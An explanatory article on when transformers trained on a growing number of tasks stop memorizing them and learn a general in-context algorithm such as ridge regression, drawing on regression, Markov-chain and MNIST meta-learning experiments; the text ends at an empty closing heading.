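# How many training tasks a network needs before it stops memorizing them and learns a general algorithm

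## What is the difference between memorizing tasks and learning a general algorithm?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to the correct answers on a body of data, and the average error on that data is the training loss. A network can reach a low training loss by storing facts about its data or by learning a procedure that also works on new data. This contrast is usually drawn for single examples, where a network may learn to recognize cats in general or only the particular photographs of cats in its training set. More recent experiments test for the same contrast with whole tasks. A network trained on a few tasks tends to memorize them, but with enough tasks the same network often learns a general procedure, and the change can be sharp.

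### Tasks and examples

A task is one rule that generates data. In linear regression, the rule is a vector of coefficients $w$, which turns any input $x$ into an output $y = w^\top x$ plus random noise. In experiments with Markov chains, which are random processes that move among a fixed set of states, the rule is the table of probabilities for going from each state to the next. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also uses urns, where a task is one urn with its own mix of balls, and a classification problem, where a task is one item paired with one label. The task count is the number of distinct tasks in the training set, and many papers call it task diversity. A task count is hard to interpret without knowing what the study counted as a task, because a thousand urns and a thousand regression vectors don't provide the same amount of variety.

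The number of training tasks is different from the amount of training data. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) fixed a list of $M$ regression vectors before training, each defining one task. For every training sequence, they picked a vector from the list at random and drew new inputs and noise. Their standard run had 500,000 steps with 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in total. With $M = 64$, those sequences came from only 64 tasks, about two million per task. Training for longer adds sequences but no tasks. The network can memorize the 64 vectors, but memorizing individual sequences doesn't help because they never repeat.

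"Unseen data" is therefore ambiguous in these studies. It can mean a test on a seen task, which combines a vector from the training list with fresh inputs and noise, or a test on a new task, which uses a vector that was not on the list but comes from the same distribution (a standard normal distribution for Raventós and colleagues).

### Learning from the context

The network receives a sequence of worked examples, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, and has to predict the next $y$ without being told which vector is in use. In-context learning means that its predictions improve as the input includes more examples, while its weights stay fixed. Garg, Tsipras and Liang (2022) showed in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* that a network can do this for linear functions absent from its training, about as accurately as least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line to points. They drew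 a new function for every training sequence, so the number of tasks was effectively unlimited and the network could not memorize them all.

The network in that study was a transformer, the design used in current language models and most experiments on this question. A transformer turns each element of the input into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An attention layer carries information from earlier positions to the current one. It compares the current vector with each earlier vector, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average information from those positions. A feedforward layer (or multi-layer perceptron, MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in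 transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) points out that only attention moves information between positions. Any use of the examples in the context therefore has to pass through attention.

The alternative to learning from the context is in-weights learning, in which the network stores the answer in its weights and produces it without using the examples in the input. The contrast goes back to Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In their first experiments, no model could do both at once. In-context learning emerged when the data had many rarely occurring classes and when items arrived in clusters. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) explains this by how often observations repeat. A network tends to store observations that recur often and to use the context for those that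 are individually rare but predictable from it. If so, the number of tasks should matter, because spreading the same number of sequences over more tasks makes each task rarer.

In-weights learning and memorizing tasks overlap but are not the same. A network that has stored 64 regression vectors must still read the context to work out which one applies, so it both memorizes its tasks and learns in context. In Wurgaft and colleagues' classification problem, by contrast, a memorizing network can ignore the context because the item itself identifies the label.

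### Two ideal predictors

To describe precisely what a network has learned, researchers compare it with two ideal Bayesian predictors that differ only in their prior, the probability given to each possible task before any examples arrive. Each example raises the probability of the tasks that fit it and lowers that of the others, and the updated probabilities are called the posterior. Each predictor then averages the predictions for all the tasks, weighted by the posterior.

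The memorizing predictor assumes that the current task is one of the $M$ training tasks $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, each equally likely at the start. Write $s_{<i}$ for the context and $s_i$ for the next element. Then

$$P_{\text{mem}}(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} p(w^{(k)} \mid s_{<i})\; p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, w^{(k)}).$$

The generalizing predictor assumes that the current task comes from the full distribution that supplied the training tasks, so an integral over all possible tasks replaces the sum:

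$$P_{\text{gen}}(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = \int p(w \mid s_{<i})\; p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, w)\; dw.$$

For linear regression both reduce to an estimate $\hat w$ of the coefficients, which then multiplies the new input. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance, and let $E_k = \sum_j (y_j - w^{(k)\top} x_j)^2$ be the total squared error that the stored vector $w^{(k)}$ makes on the examples $(x_j, y_j)$ in the context. The memorizing predictor then uses

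$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_k e^{-E_k/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(k)}}{\sum_k e^{-E_k/2\sigma^2}}.$$

This is a weighted average of the stored vectors, in which a vector that fits the context badly gets an exponentially small weight. When the tasks come from a standard normal distribution, the generalizing predictor is ridge regression:

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

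where $X$ stacks the inputs, $y$ stacks the outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. Without the term $\sigma^2 I$ this would be ordinary least squares. The extra term pulls the estimate toward zero, the centre of the prior, and the pull is stronger when the data are noisy.

The memorizing sum has one term for every training task, so a network that computes it must hold all $M$ vectors in its weights. The ridge formula doesn't include the list of training tasks, so it is the same short calculation whether training involved 64 vectors or 64 million. Ridge regression is a general algorithm in that sense, but it still assumes that some tasks are likelier than others, and it is optimal only for tasks that come from the assumed distribution.

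An example with one coefficient shows how much the two predictors can differ. Suppose the training tasks have slopes −1 and 2, and the noise variance is 0.25. A new task has slope 0.7, and its first example is $x = 1$, $y = 0.8$. Slope −1 misses this point by 1.8 and slope 2 misses it by 1.2, so their weights before normalization are $e^{-6.48} \approx 0.0015$ and $e^{-2.88} \approx 0.056$. Slope 2 gets about 97% of the probability, so the memorizing predictor estimates a slope of about 1.92. Ridge regression estimates $0.8 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.64$.

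Now suppose there are ten examples, all at $x = 1$, with outputs that average 0.7. The odds in favour of slope 2 over slope −1 have grown to $e^{24}$, or roughly 26 billion to one, and the memorizing predictor gives 2.00. Ridge regression gives $7 / 10.25$, or about 0.68. The true slope is not on the memorizing predictor's list, so more data only shifts nearly all the probability to the listed slope that fits best, even though that slope is wrong.

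On a seen task, the memorizing predictor has the advantage instead, because it chooses from a short list of candidates. This helps most when there are few examples. If the true slope is 2 and the first example is $x = 1$, $y = 2$, the memorizing predictor gives 2.00, while ridge regression gives 1.60. After ten such examples, ridge regression gives 1.95.

Markov chains have a discrete counterpart for each formula. The memorizing predictor averages the stored probability tables, weighted by how well each explains the sequence so far. The generalizing predictor counts. Gibson and colleagues use chains with $C = 10$ states and draw the tables from a flat prior, under which the best estimate of the probability that state $\tau$ follows the current state $\mu$ is

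$$\frac{m_{\tau\mu} + 1}{n_\mu + C}.$$

Here $n_\mu$ is the number of earlier moves out of $\mu$, and $m_{\tau\mu}$ is the number of those that went to $\tau$. If there were six such moves and four went to $\tau$, the estimate is 5/16, or about 0.31. The added ones, called pseudo-counts, serve the same purpose as the pull toward zero in ridge regression. Picking a chain from a list takes much less evidence than estimating one from scratch. Gibson and colleagues compared the ideal predictors with 128 stored chains and found that the memorizing predictor neared its best performance after about 100 symbols, while the counting rule needed around 10,000 to become comparable.

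Papers use different names for memorizing tasks and learning a general algorithm. Raventós and colleagues call the memorizing predictor dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), and *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) calls the two approaches to Markov chains "retrieval" and "inference".

### Why memorizing should win

On seen tasks no predictor does better on average than the memorizing one. The argument for regression takes one line. For any context $S$ and any prediction $f$,

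$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - y)^2 \mid S\big] = \big(f - \mathbb{E}[y \mid S]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid S).$$

No predictor can reduce the variance term. The other term is zero only when $f$ equals the expected value of $y$ given the context, and because the training tasks come from the list, the memorizing predictor outputs this expected value. Every other procedure, including ridge regression, has a higher expected training loss, by an amount equal to the average squared difference between its predictions and those of the memorizing predictor. Gibson and colleagues report the same ordering for Markov chains. They add that it holds for ideal predictors with unlimited memory, and that the limits of a real architecture could reverse it when there are many chains.

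Training therefore pushes toward memorizing, and every training sequence comes from a task on the list. Yet networks trained on enough tasks learn a general algorithm instead. In a regression experiment, Raventós and colleagues found that such networks matched ridge regression, even though other solutions had a lower training loss.

A shrinking penalty for generalizing could be part of the answer. As the list of tasks grows, more of the stored vectors lie near any new one, and the memorizing predictor's output moves closer to that of ridge regression. But the networks of Raventós and colleagues approached ridge regression much faster than the memorizing predictor did, so the shrinking penalty cannot fully explain the change. Another possible explanation is that the network lacks room to store the tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues object that such a network could fall short in many ways, and that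 a lack of room does not explain why it should settle on the one procedure that fits the true source of the tasks. They also ask why some networks find the general solution early in training and later switch to memorizing, a pattern called transient generalization.

### How to tell which one a network has learned

The simplest way to tell the two apart is to test the network on new tasks. Ridge regression keeps no record of the training tasks, so it performs equally well on seen and new ones, as *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) notes. A network that does much better on seen tasks must be using such a record. The paper uses the gap between the errors on seen and new tasks to measure what it calls task generalization. A small gap is weaker evidence of a general algorithm, because an untrained network has no gap either, and with enough training tasks even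 the memorizing predictor does passably on new ones.

For this reason researchers also compare the network's outputs with those of the two ideal predictors. Raventós and colleagues give all three the same sequences and average the squared differences, separately for seen and new tasks. New tasks are more informative because the ideal predictors differ more on them. In the two-slope case, after ten examples, they differ by only 0.05 when the true slope is 2, a seen task, and by more than 1.3 when it is 0.7, a new one. Gibson and colleagues, whose outputs are probabilities, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and weight seen and new chains equally in the average.

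Wurgaft and colleagues condense the comparison into one number. If $h$ is the network, $d$ is a distance between outputs, and $G$ and $M$ now stand for the generalizing and memorizing predictors, their relative distance is

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h, G) - d(h, M)}{d(G, M)}\right).$$

The measure equals 0 when the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 when it matches the memorizing one. This assumes that the network lies somewhere on a line between the two, which can be false early in training, for instance when a regression network gives the same average answer to every input. Wurgaft and colleagues clip values that fall outside the range. A value near 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the network may be a blend of the two predictors or just equally far from both, so it helps to check the two absolute distances as well.

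All these measures concern behaviour, and two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal computations. A match with ridge regression, for example, does not show that the network runs an optimization process internally (learned optimization). Intervening on the network can provide some evidence about those computations. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) replaces the vector that represents a word with a random one, which removes whatever the vector had stored about the word. If the network still completes the task, it must be getting its answer from the context.

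## How does the switch show up in linear regression?

The claim that a sharp threshold separates memorizing from generalizing comes from a regression experiment by Raventós and colleagues, although the curves they measured are smooth. They trained a series of networks, each on a larger set of regression vectors than the last.

### The experiment

A task is a vector of eight coefficients. Each sequence contains up to 16 examples from one task, with noise variance 0.25, and the network predicts every $y$ from the examples before it. A full sequence therefore contains 16 regression problems, with 0 to 15 earlier examples to use. The training loss is the average squared error over all of them. On seen tasks, the two ideal predictors differ most in their early predictions, because fewer than eight examples cannot determine eight coefficients and the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

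The main network is a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers. Each layer has two attention heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel, and the network represents each position by 128 numbers. Training lasted 500,000 steps. The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, rose during the first half and fell during the second. Raventós and colleagues trained a separate network for each task count, in powers of two up to $2^{20}$ (about a million). The total amount of data stayed the same, so each task had fewer sequences as the task count rose, from about 7,800 at $2^{14}$ tasks to 122 at $2^{20}$.

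### From memorizing to ridge regression

A network trained on up to about $2^6$ (64) tasks memorizes them. Its error on those tasks nearly matches that of the memorizing predictor, which is the lowest possible, but its error on new tasks is far above that of ridge regression.

Above 64 training tasks, the network starts to behave less like the memorizing predictor. Its error becomes higher than that predictor's on seen tasks and much lower on new ones. At the largest task counts, it closely matches ridge regression on both. Tests on tasks that lie between two seen ones show the same change.

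A rough calculation shows why the memorizing predictor improves much more slowly on new tasks as its list grows. In eight dimensions, a typical task vector has length 2.8. The nearest stored vector to a typical new task is about 2 units away when 64 vectors are stored, and still about 0.9 away when 32,768 are stored. Using the nearest of 32,768 vectors to make predictions would add about 0.8 to the expected squared error, more than three times the noise variance. With the same number of training tasks, the trained network's predictions on new tasks are already close to those of ridge regression.

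The network's error on new tasks falls gradually over many doublings of the task count, without a jump, so the error curve alone doesn't give a threshold. One could place the threshold near $2^6$ tasks, where the network's predictions start to differ from the memorizing predictor's, or at any later point where they seem close enough to those of ridge regression.

### Finding a threshold in a smooth curve

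Raventós and colleagues avoided this arbitrary choice by measuring how the network's distance from each ideal predictor changes with more data from the same tasks. They raised the batch size, the number of sequences in each training step, from 256 to 512 and 1,024. They kept the number of steps and the list of tasks the same, so each network saw two or four times as many sequences per task.

Up to $2^{14}$ tasks, the extra data from larger batches moved the networks towards the memorizing predictor on seen tasks. From $2^{10}$ to $2^{14}$ tasks, it also moved them away from ridge regression on both seen and new tasks. From $2^{15}$ tasks upwards the effect reversed, and more data from the same limited list brought the networks closer to ridge regression. This is surprising, because more data gives the network more chances to learn each vector on the list. If one plots the distance to ridge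 regression against the task count, with one curve for each batch size, the task-count threshold is where the curves cross, between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$.

The amount of data per task cannot explain the reversal by itself. At $2^{14}$ tasks, doubling the batch size from 256 to 512 raises the number of sequences per task from about 7,800 to 15,600 and moves the network away from ridge regression. At $2^{15}$ tasks, doubling it from 512 to 1,024 produces the same rise but moves the network closer to ridge regression.

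This kind of threshold describes how the network changes with more data, which can differ from how it behaves at the end of a given run. With $2^{12}$ tasks, for example, the network already does much better on new tasks than the memorizing predictor, but it still counts as below the threshold because more data would make it less like ridge regression.

### Would longer training bring memorizing back?

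Below the threshold, Raventós and colleagues found that networks approached ridge regression only temporarily. The distance to ridge regression fell early in training, reached a minimum at some step $t^*$, and then rose as the network approached the memorizing predictor. If $t^*$ came after the end of training, such a network would look the same as one that had converged to ridge regression. The crossing of the curves therefore does not rule out that the networks above the threshold are slow memorizers, so the experiment needed further checks.

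Raventós and colleagues checked whether the result depended on how the extra data was supplied. Doubling the number of steps to one million, at batch size 256, put the crossing at the same task count as doubling the batch size had. They also compared three schedules with the same total number of sequences, from 250,000 steps at batch size 512 to a million steps at batch size 128. At every task count, the networks from all three schedules were the same distance from each of the two ideal predictors. This rules out batch size as the cause, but all these runs are fairly short.

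The much longer runs used a smaller transformer, with four layers and 64 numbers per position. Its threshold is lower, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. These runs lasted two million steps at batch size 512, four times as long as before and with eight times the data of the shortest run. The threshold stayed where it was. If the networks just above it had only been slow to memorize, some of them should have turned back towards memorizing in the extra time, and the threshold should have moved up. The networks above the threshold also followed almost the same learning curves as networks trained on unlimited tasks, and ended with similar accuracy.

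The time of closest approach offers a more quantitative test. For most task counts up to $2^{10}$, the small network's $t^*$ followed a power law,

$$t^* \propto M^{0.47},$$

where $M$ is the task count. Under this law, doubling the number of tasks delays the turn towards memorizing by about 38%, and going from $2^{10}$ to $2^{12}$ tasks slightly less than doubles the time. But above $2^{10}$ tasks there was no turn at all. The distance to ridge regression kept falling until the two-million-step run ended, well past the time that the law predicts. Raventós and colleagues take this break as a sign that networks on the two sides of the threshold learn in different ways.

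This is good evidence against simple undertraining, but it has two weaknesses. First, the two tests disagree at $2^{11}$ tasks, because the power law breaks above $2^{10}$ while the crossing method puts the small network's threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$. Second, the learning rate fell to zero by the end of each long run, so the last steps could hardly change the network, even if its behavior was about to change. Raventós and colleagues mention the falling learning rate and the finite length of their runs as limitations.

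The same pattern appears without a falling learning rate. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, repeated the experiment with a learning rate that rose for 50,000 steps and then stayed constant for another 100,000. They kept eight coefficients and 16 examples but halved the noise variance to 0.125, and they used a transformer with only two layers and 512 numbers per position. They trained on about 154 million sequences, close to the original total. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended near the memorizing predictor, those trained on 362 or more ended near ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between.

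Their timings also suggest that the networks just above the threshold were not about to turn. The error on new tasks reached its minimum after 14,700 steps with 128 tasks and after 29,700 steps, a fifth of the way through training, with 256 tasks. If the networks above the threshold only needed more training to turn, those just below it should have turned near the end of training.

Even so, Carroll and colleagues don't rule out undertraining. They also consider limited capacity and a loss of the network's ability to change late in training, but reach no firm conclusion. The networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks were still improving very slowly when training stopped. Those trained on 362 to 724 tasks ended near ridge regression, but their error on new tasks was lowest between steps 28,300 and 39,900 and was higher by the end. The lowest error came near the end of training only with 1,024 or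 more tasks. A criterion based on the direction of change might therefore give a higher threshold for this network than the 362 tasks at which it starts to resemble ridge regression.

The exponent of 0.47 does not carry over to this setup either. With 16 tasks, error on new tasks was lowest after 2,570 steps. With 128 tasks, it was lowest after 14,700 steps, nearly six times as many, while the power law would predict a factor of about 2.7. The learning rate was still rising at both points, which makes step counts hard to compare, but the mismatch is a reason to treat the exponent as specific to one network and training schedule.

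Work on Markov chains suggests that there is a real limit on memorizing, though again by extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues found that above roughly $2^8$ chains, their network could memorize only some of them. A linear extrapolation suggests that it would memorize none beyond about 5,000. They got a consistent estimate from the time needed to memorize, which appears to grow without bound as the number of chains approaches a critical value. They present this critical value as a hypothesis.

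### Comparing the weights

So far the evidence has come from the networks' outputs. Raventós and colleagues also compared the weights of the small networks with those of networks trained on unlimited tasks. The comparison uses a common picture of training, in which each setting of the weights is a point in a landscape and the loss is its height. Two networks lie in the same basin if one can go from one to the other without climbing. To test this, they averaged the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of two networks and computed the loss barrier

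$$L\!\left(\frac{\theta_1 + \theta_2}{2}\right) - \frac{L(\theta_1) + L(\theta_2)}{2}.$$

A value near zero means the averaged network works about as well as the two originals, while a large value means the loss rises between them.

At each task count, they trained four networks with different randomly chosen tasks but the same initial weights, inputs, noise and other random elements. They also trained four networks this way on unlimited tasks. This gave 16 pairs of one limited and one unlimited network at each task count, and six pairs of unlimited networks as a baseline. For each mixed pair, $L$ was the loss on the limited network's tasks.

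The barrier was large for networks trained on fewer than about $2^{13}$ tasks and small for the rest. Networks trained on many tasks also had weights closer to those of networks trained on unlimited tasks. A network trained on a long but finite list of tasks thus seems to find much the same solution as one that never sees the same task twice.

The comparison is less helpful for locating the switch. The barrier becomes small at $2^{13}$ tasks, above the threshold of $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ that the crossing method gives for the same small network. With $2^{12}$ tasks, a network already moves towards ridge regression when it gets more data, but a barrier still separates it from the unlimited networks. A barrier on the straight line between two networks also doesn't prove that they lie in separate basins, because a curved path might avoid the barrier.

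### Tasks from a different distribution

Raventós and colleagues also tested whether transformers have a particular tendency to learn ridge regression. They drew the coefficients from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than the normal distribution. Ridge regression is then no longer the generalizing predictor. The exact generalizing predictor is harder to compute, so they used a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks as a stand-in and measured the error on new tasks.

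The threshold for the main network was again between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. Above this threshold, training on more data from the same list of tasks brought the error on new tasks closer to that of the stand-in. The network therefore seems to learn a procedure suited to the distribution its training tasks came from, even though it sees only a finite sample of them. This test compares only errors, so it is weaker evidence about the procedure than the direct comparison with ridge regression.

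### Why the threshold differs between studies

The switch from memorizing to generalizing is easy to reproduce. Wurgaft and colleagues found it in all their regression conditions after only 100,000 steps. The number of tasks at which it happens is much less consistent across studies, partly because they define the switch differently.

In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) used the original regression setup, with eight coefficients and noise variance 0.25, and sorted the networks by their final behaviour on new tasks. Networks trained on up to $2^6$ tasks matched the memorizing predictor, and those trained on $2^{12}$ or more matched ridge regression. Networks trained on $2^7$ to $2^{11}$ tasks matched neither, though all of them had matched ridge regression earlier in training before drifting away from it. Carroll and colleagues later studied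 this effect, called transient generalization, in detail.

The figure of $2^{12}$ is consistent with the original threshold, which is at least four times higher, because the two studies measured different things. A network with $2^{12}$ tasks can end up close to ridge regression and still move slightly away from it when it gets more data. It then counts as generalizing by its final behaviour, even though its direction of change puts it below the original threshold.

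Carroll and colleagues report much lower figures, with memorizing up to 128 tasks and ridge regression from 362, but they also used a different network, noise level and training schedule. They warn that these differences make some of their results not directly comparable with the original ones. In the original experiments, too, the threshold changed with the number of coefficients, the size of the network and the use of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The threshold of $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ tasks is therefore specific to one network and one version of the problem.

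### In what sense it is a phase transition

Raventós and colleagues call the change an algorithmic phase transition, borrowing the physics term for changes such as the freezing of water. Only an infinitely large system has a perfectly sharp transition, and any finite simulation shows a smooth one. Physicists often locate the transition by simulating systems of several sizes and finding where their curves cross. Raventós and colleagues use the same idea, with the amount of data per task in place of system size.

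The argument for a sharp switch is that more data moves a network away from ridge regression below the threshold and closer to it above the threshold. As data increases, the curve of behaviour against task count should therefore become steeper around the threshold. With infinitely many sequences per task, the curve would become a step, with memorizing below the threshold and ridge regression above it.

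No one has observed that step. The evidence comes from training the main network on two and four times the original data, and the small network on up to eight times. The argument also holds only if the direction of change stays the same however much data the network gets. If a network with $2^{15}$ tasks turned towards memorizing after a hundred times more training, the crossing would move to higher task counts as training continued, and there would be no fixed threshold. The crossing did not move in any of the runs Raventós and colleagues report, which makes a fixed threshold plausible over that range.

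The term also doesn't imply that a network changes suddenly during training, or that its error on new tasks drops sharply between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. Networks just below and just above the threshold behave almost alike at the original amount of data, and differ mainly in how they respond to more training on the same tasks.

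## Can a transformer learn a learning algorithm that works on unseen datasets?

In the regression experiments, new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. A method like gradient descent is more general, since it can learn to classify photographs as well as handwriting. Meta-learning researchers try to train networks that can learn this broadly, and they encountered task memorization several years before the regression experiments.

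### Memorization in earlier meta-learning

A meta-learner receives a few labelled examples from a task and then answers queries about it. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) showed that such a network can reach a low training loss while ignoring the examples. In one experiment, each task is one object, and the network must judge from a picture how far the object has turned from its reference position. For an unfamiliar object, only the labelled examples can reveal that position. But there were just 50 training objects, so a network could recognize the object in the query and recall its reference position from the weights. It would then do well on new pictures of those 50 objects but badly on new objects.

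Yin and colleagues call this complete memorization and define it as

$$I(\hat y^*; \mathcal{D} \mid x^*, \theta) = 0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information the examples $\mathcal{D}$ give about the prediction $\hat y^*$ when the query $x^*$ and the weights $\theta$ are already known. When it is zero, the prediction doesn't depend on the examples, which is pure in-weights learning. The memorizing predictor for regression differs because its predictions do depend on the examples.

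The usual remedy is to shuffle the labels, so that the same class is number 3 in one task and number 1 in another and the query alone cannot determine the answer. Yin and colleagues removed the shuffling from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and trained with MAML, a method that learns starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent should solve a new task. On new characters, with 20 classes and one example of each, accuracy was 7.8%, compared with 5% for guessing. Penalizing the information stored in the weights raised accuracy to 83.3%. In the object experiment, the networks that memorized had a lower training error than those that used the examples, so training loss favoured memorizing there too.

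### Thousands of tasks from one dataset

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, left the training objective alone and varied the number of tasks. They started from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and made each task by scrambling it in two ways:

$$D^{(k)} = \{(A^{(k)} \bar x_i,\; \rho^{(k)}(\bar y_i))\}.$$

Each task pairs a random matrix $A^{(k)}$ with a permutation $\rho^{(k)}$. The matrix replaces every pixel of the image $\bar x_i$ with a random mixture of all the image's pixels, and the permutation reassigns the ten labels, so every 3 might be labeled 7. The number of tasks is the number of these pairs fixed before training, and all tasks use the same handwritten images.

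Shuffling the labels doesn't by itself prevent memorization in this setup. Each task scrambles its images with its own matrix, so a network can identify the task from a scrambled image and output the labels it memorized for that task.

The transformer reads a sequence of up to 100 images from one task and, as in the regression experiments, predicts each image's label from the examples before it. The test images come from a part of the dataset not used in training.

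For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues trained a plain classifier that receives a single image and no examples, so it can only store the tasks in its weights. The number of tasks it could fit grew roughly in proportion to its size. But once the transformer was large enough and trained on enough tasks (at least $2^{13}$, or 8,192), it could fit a seemingly unlimited number of them and also worked on new ones. This threshold is of the same order of magnitude as the one for regression, but the tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much. A larger network helped here, which seems to conflict with some later results on model size.

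### Memorizing, identifying and learning

To find out what the transformer had learned, Kirsch and colleagues measured how much it improved with examples by subtracting the accuracy of its first prediction in a sequence from that of its last. They measured this gain on tasks seen in training, new tasks made from the same dataset, and new tasks made from another dataset.

With few training tasks, the gain from further examples was close to zero everywhere. The network recognized a seen task at once and answered from memory, so further examples did not help. With more training tasks, a gain appeared on seen tasks only, because the network now used the examples to identify which of its memorized tasks it was facing. With still more, the gain extended to new tasks and to the other dataset. Recall cannot produce a gain on new tasks, because their label order is random and the first guess is right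 only 10% of the time on average.

The first two phases both correspond to the memorizing predictor. An ideal version of it would probably never need the second phase, because one image should be enough to identify the task. Undoing the wrong scrambling would not produce a digit. The network therefore seems to need several examples because of its own limits rather than a lack of evidence.

The last transition, to general learning, can be abrupt. Kirsch and colleagues trained a smaller transformer with 32 random seeds at each of several task counts. The final training losses fell into two clusters, one for memorizing (which includes identifying) and one for general learning, with almost nothing in between. Around 6,000 tasks, some runs ended in the general cluster, and at higher counts all of them did. The general solutions had the lower training loss, although an ideal memorizer would have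 an even lower loss on seen tasks. Kirsch and colleagues attribute this to the network's fixed capacity, which makes memorizing harder as tasks are added.

The task-count threshold varied between experiments. In one set of runs, networks trained on $2^{14}$ tasks still memorized them, while those trained on $2^{16}$ generalized. The shift from memorizing to generalizing was also much smoother in test loss on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures.

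### Transfer to other datasets

The test on unseen datasets used a transformer trained on $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) tasks, all made from MNIST. The transformer received 99 labelled examples and had to classify the hundredth image. The unseen datasets included KMNIST, which contains Japanese characters, and CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs. All the datasets have ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

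| Method | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% |
| Gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% |
| VSML | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% |

The transformer performed nearly as well as VSML, an earlier meta-learner, without VSML's built-in structure for favouring general learning. On Fashion MNIST, the transformer did as well after training on MNIST tasks as after training on Fashion MNIST tasks. Training on Fashion MNIST tasks and testing on MNIST also worked, but less well.

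After tuning, the gradient descent baseline was a linear classifier that updates its weights once for each example, so it is not the best one can do with 99 examples. Each average is also based on at most 768 predictions, so the transformer's lead of 3.4 points on MNIST could be due to chance. Its leads of 11 points on Fashion MNIST and 15 points on KMNIST are much less likely to be due to chance.

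The learned algorithm does poorly on photographs, partly because it works from raw pixels and 99 examples are too few to learn what matters in them. So Kirsch and colleagues passed the images through a ResNet, an image network already trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, and scrambled its outputs instead of the pixels. They still trained the transformer only on MNIST, but its accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45%.

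Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, built on this work with 30 small image datasets from ten domains, such as plants and vehicles. They left one domain out of training and report that their transformer generalized to it. However, their system also used a ResNet trained on ImageNet, which may already have seen images from that domain.

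### Memory at prediction time

The LSTM's low scores led Kirsch and colleagues to ask what limits a learned algorithm. A network that learns from its context must keep what it has learned in its state, the numbers that carry information from earlier examples to the current prediction, because it cannot store it in its weights. An LSTM's state is a vector of fixed length, while a transformer's state consists of the vectors that attention can look up, so it grows with the number of layers and examples.

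They varied the state size in several architectures and found that it predicted performance better than parameter count (the number of weights) did. Architectures with equal state sizes performed about equally well, even when their parameter counts were very different.

By a rough calculation from Kirsch and colleagues' settings, the transformer and the LSTM in the table each have between three and four million weights, but after 100 examples the transformer can use about 200,000 stored numbers and the LSTM only about 500. The LSTM's small memory may not be the only reason for its poor result, because Kirsch and colleagues found larger LSTMs harder to train.

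A later result on in-context learners for tabular data also suggests that the number of weights matters less than the size of the state. *GeneICL* (2026) cites work by Balef and colleagues, who applied a single transformer layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. The model predicted about as well with a fraction of the weights. Repeating a layer saves weights but need not reduce the state, because each pass can produce new vectors for attention to look up.

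### Getting stuck during training

When trained on many tasks, the transformer often seemed to learn nothing for a long time. In a run with $2^{16}$ tasks, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During this plateau, the network learned small accidental regularities in the training tasks, and its loss on new tasks rose slightly.

The plateau makes task counts harder to interpret. Training on more tasks lengthened it, and some networks had neither memorized nor generalized after 50,000 steps. Networks learned a general algorithm within those steps only with enough tasks, but not too many, and a large enough batch. Larger batches reduced the number of steps spent on the plateau but increased the total number of tasks the network had to process before leaving it.

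Biasing the training tasks worked better. Kirsch and colleagues gave part of each batch the same label order instead of a random one, which made that part easier to memorize. The plateau disappeared, and the network went smoothly from memorizing to general learning, even when the bias was strong. The transformer in the transfer test was trained this way, with a 90% bias towards one label order. Kirsch and colleagues leave open why early memorizing should lead to a general algorithm. They also added strong weight decay to try to make networks with too few training tasks generalize late in training, but this didn't work.

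In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on about three million synthetic classification tasks and faced a similar difficulty. Direct training could leave the model no better than guessing, so they first had it imitate a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and only later trained it on the true labels alone. The resulting model's accuracy on new tasks rose steadily as the number of examples in the context grew from 8 to 1,024.

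### Later general-purpose learners

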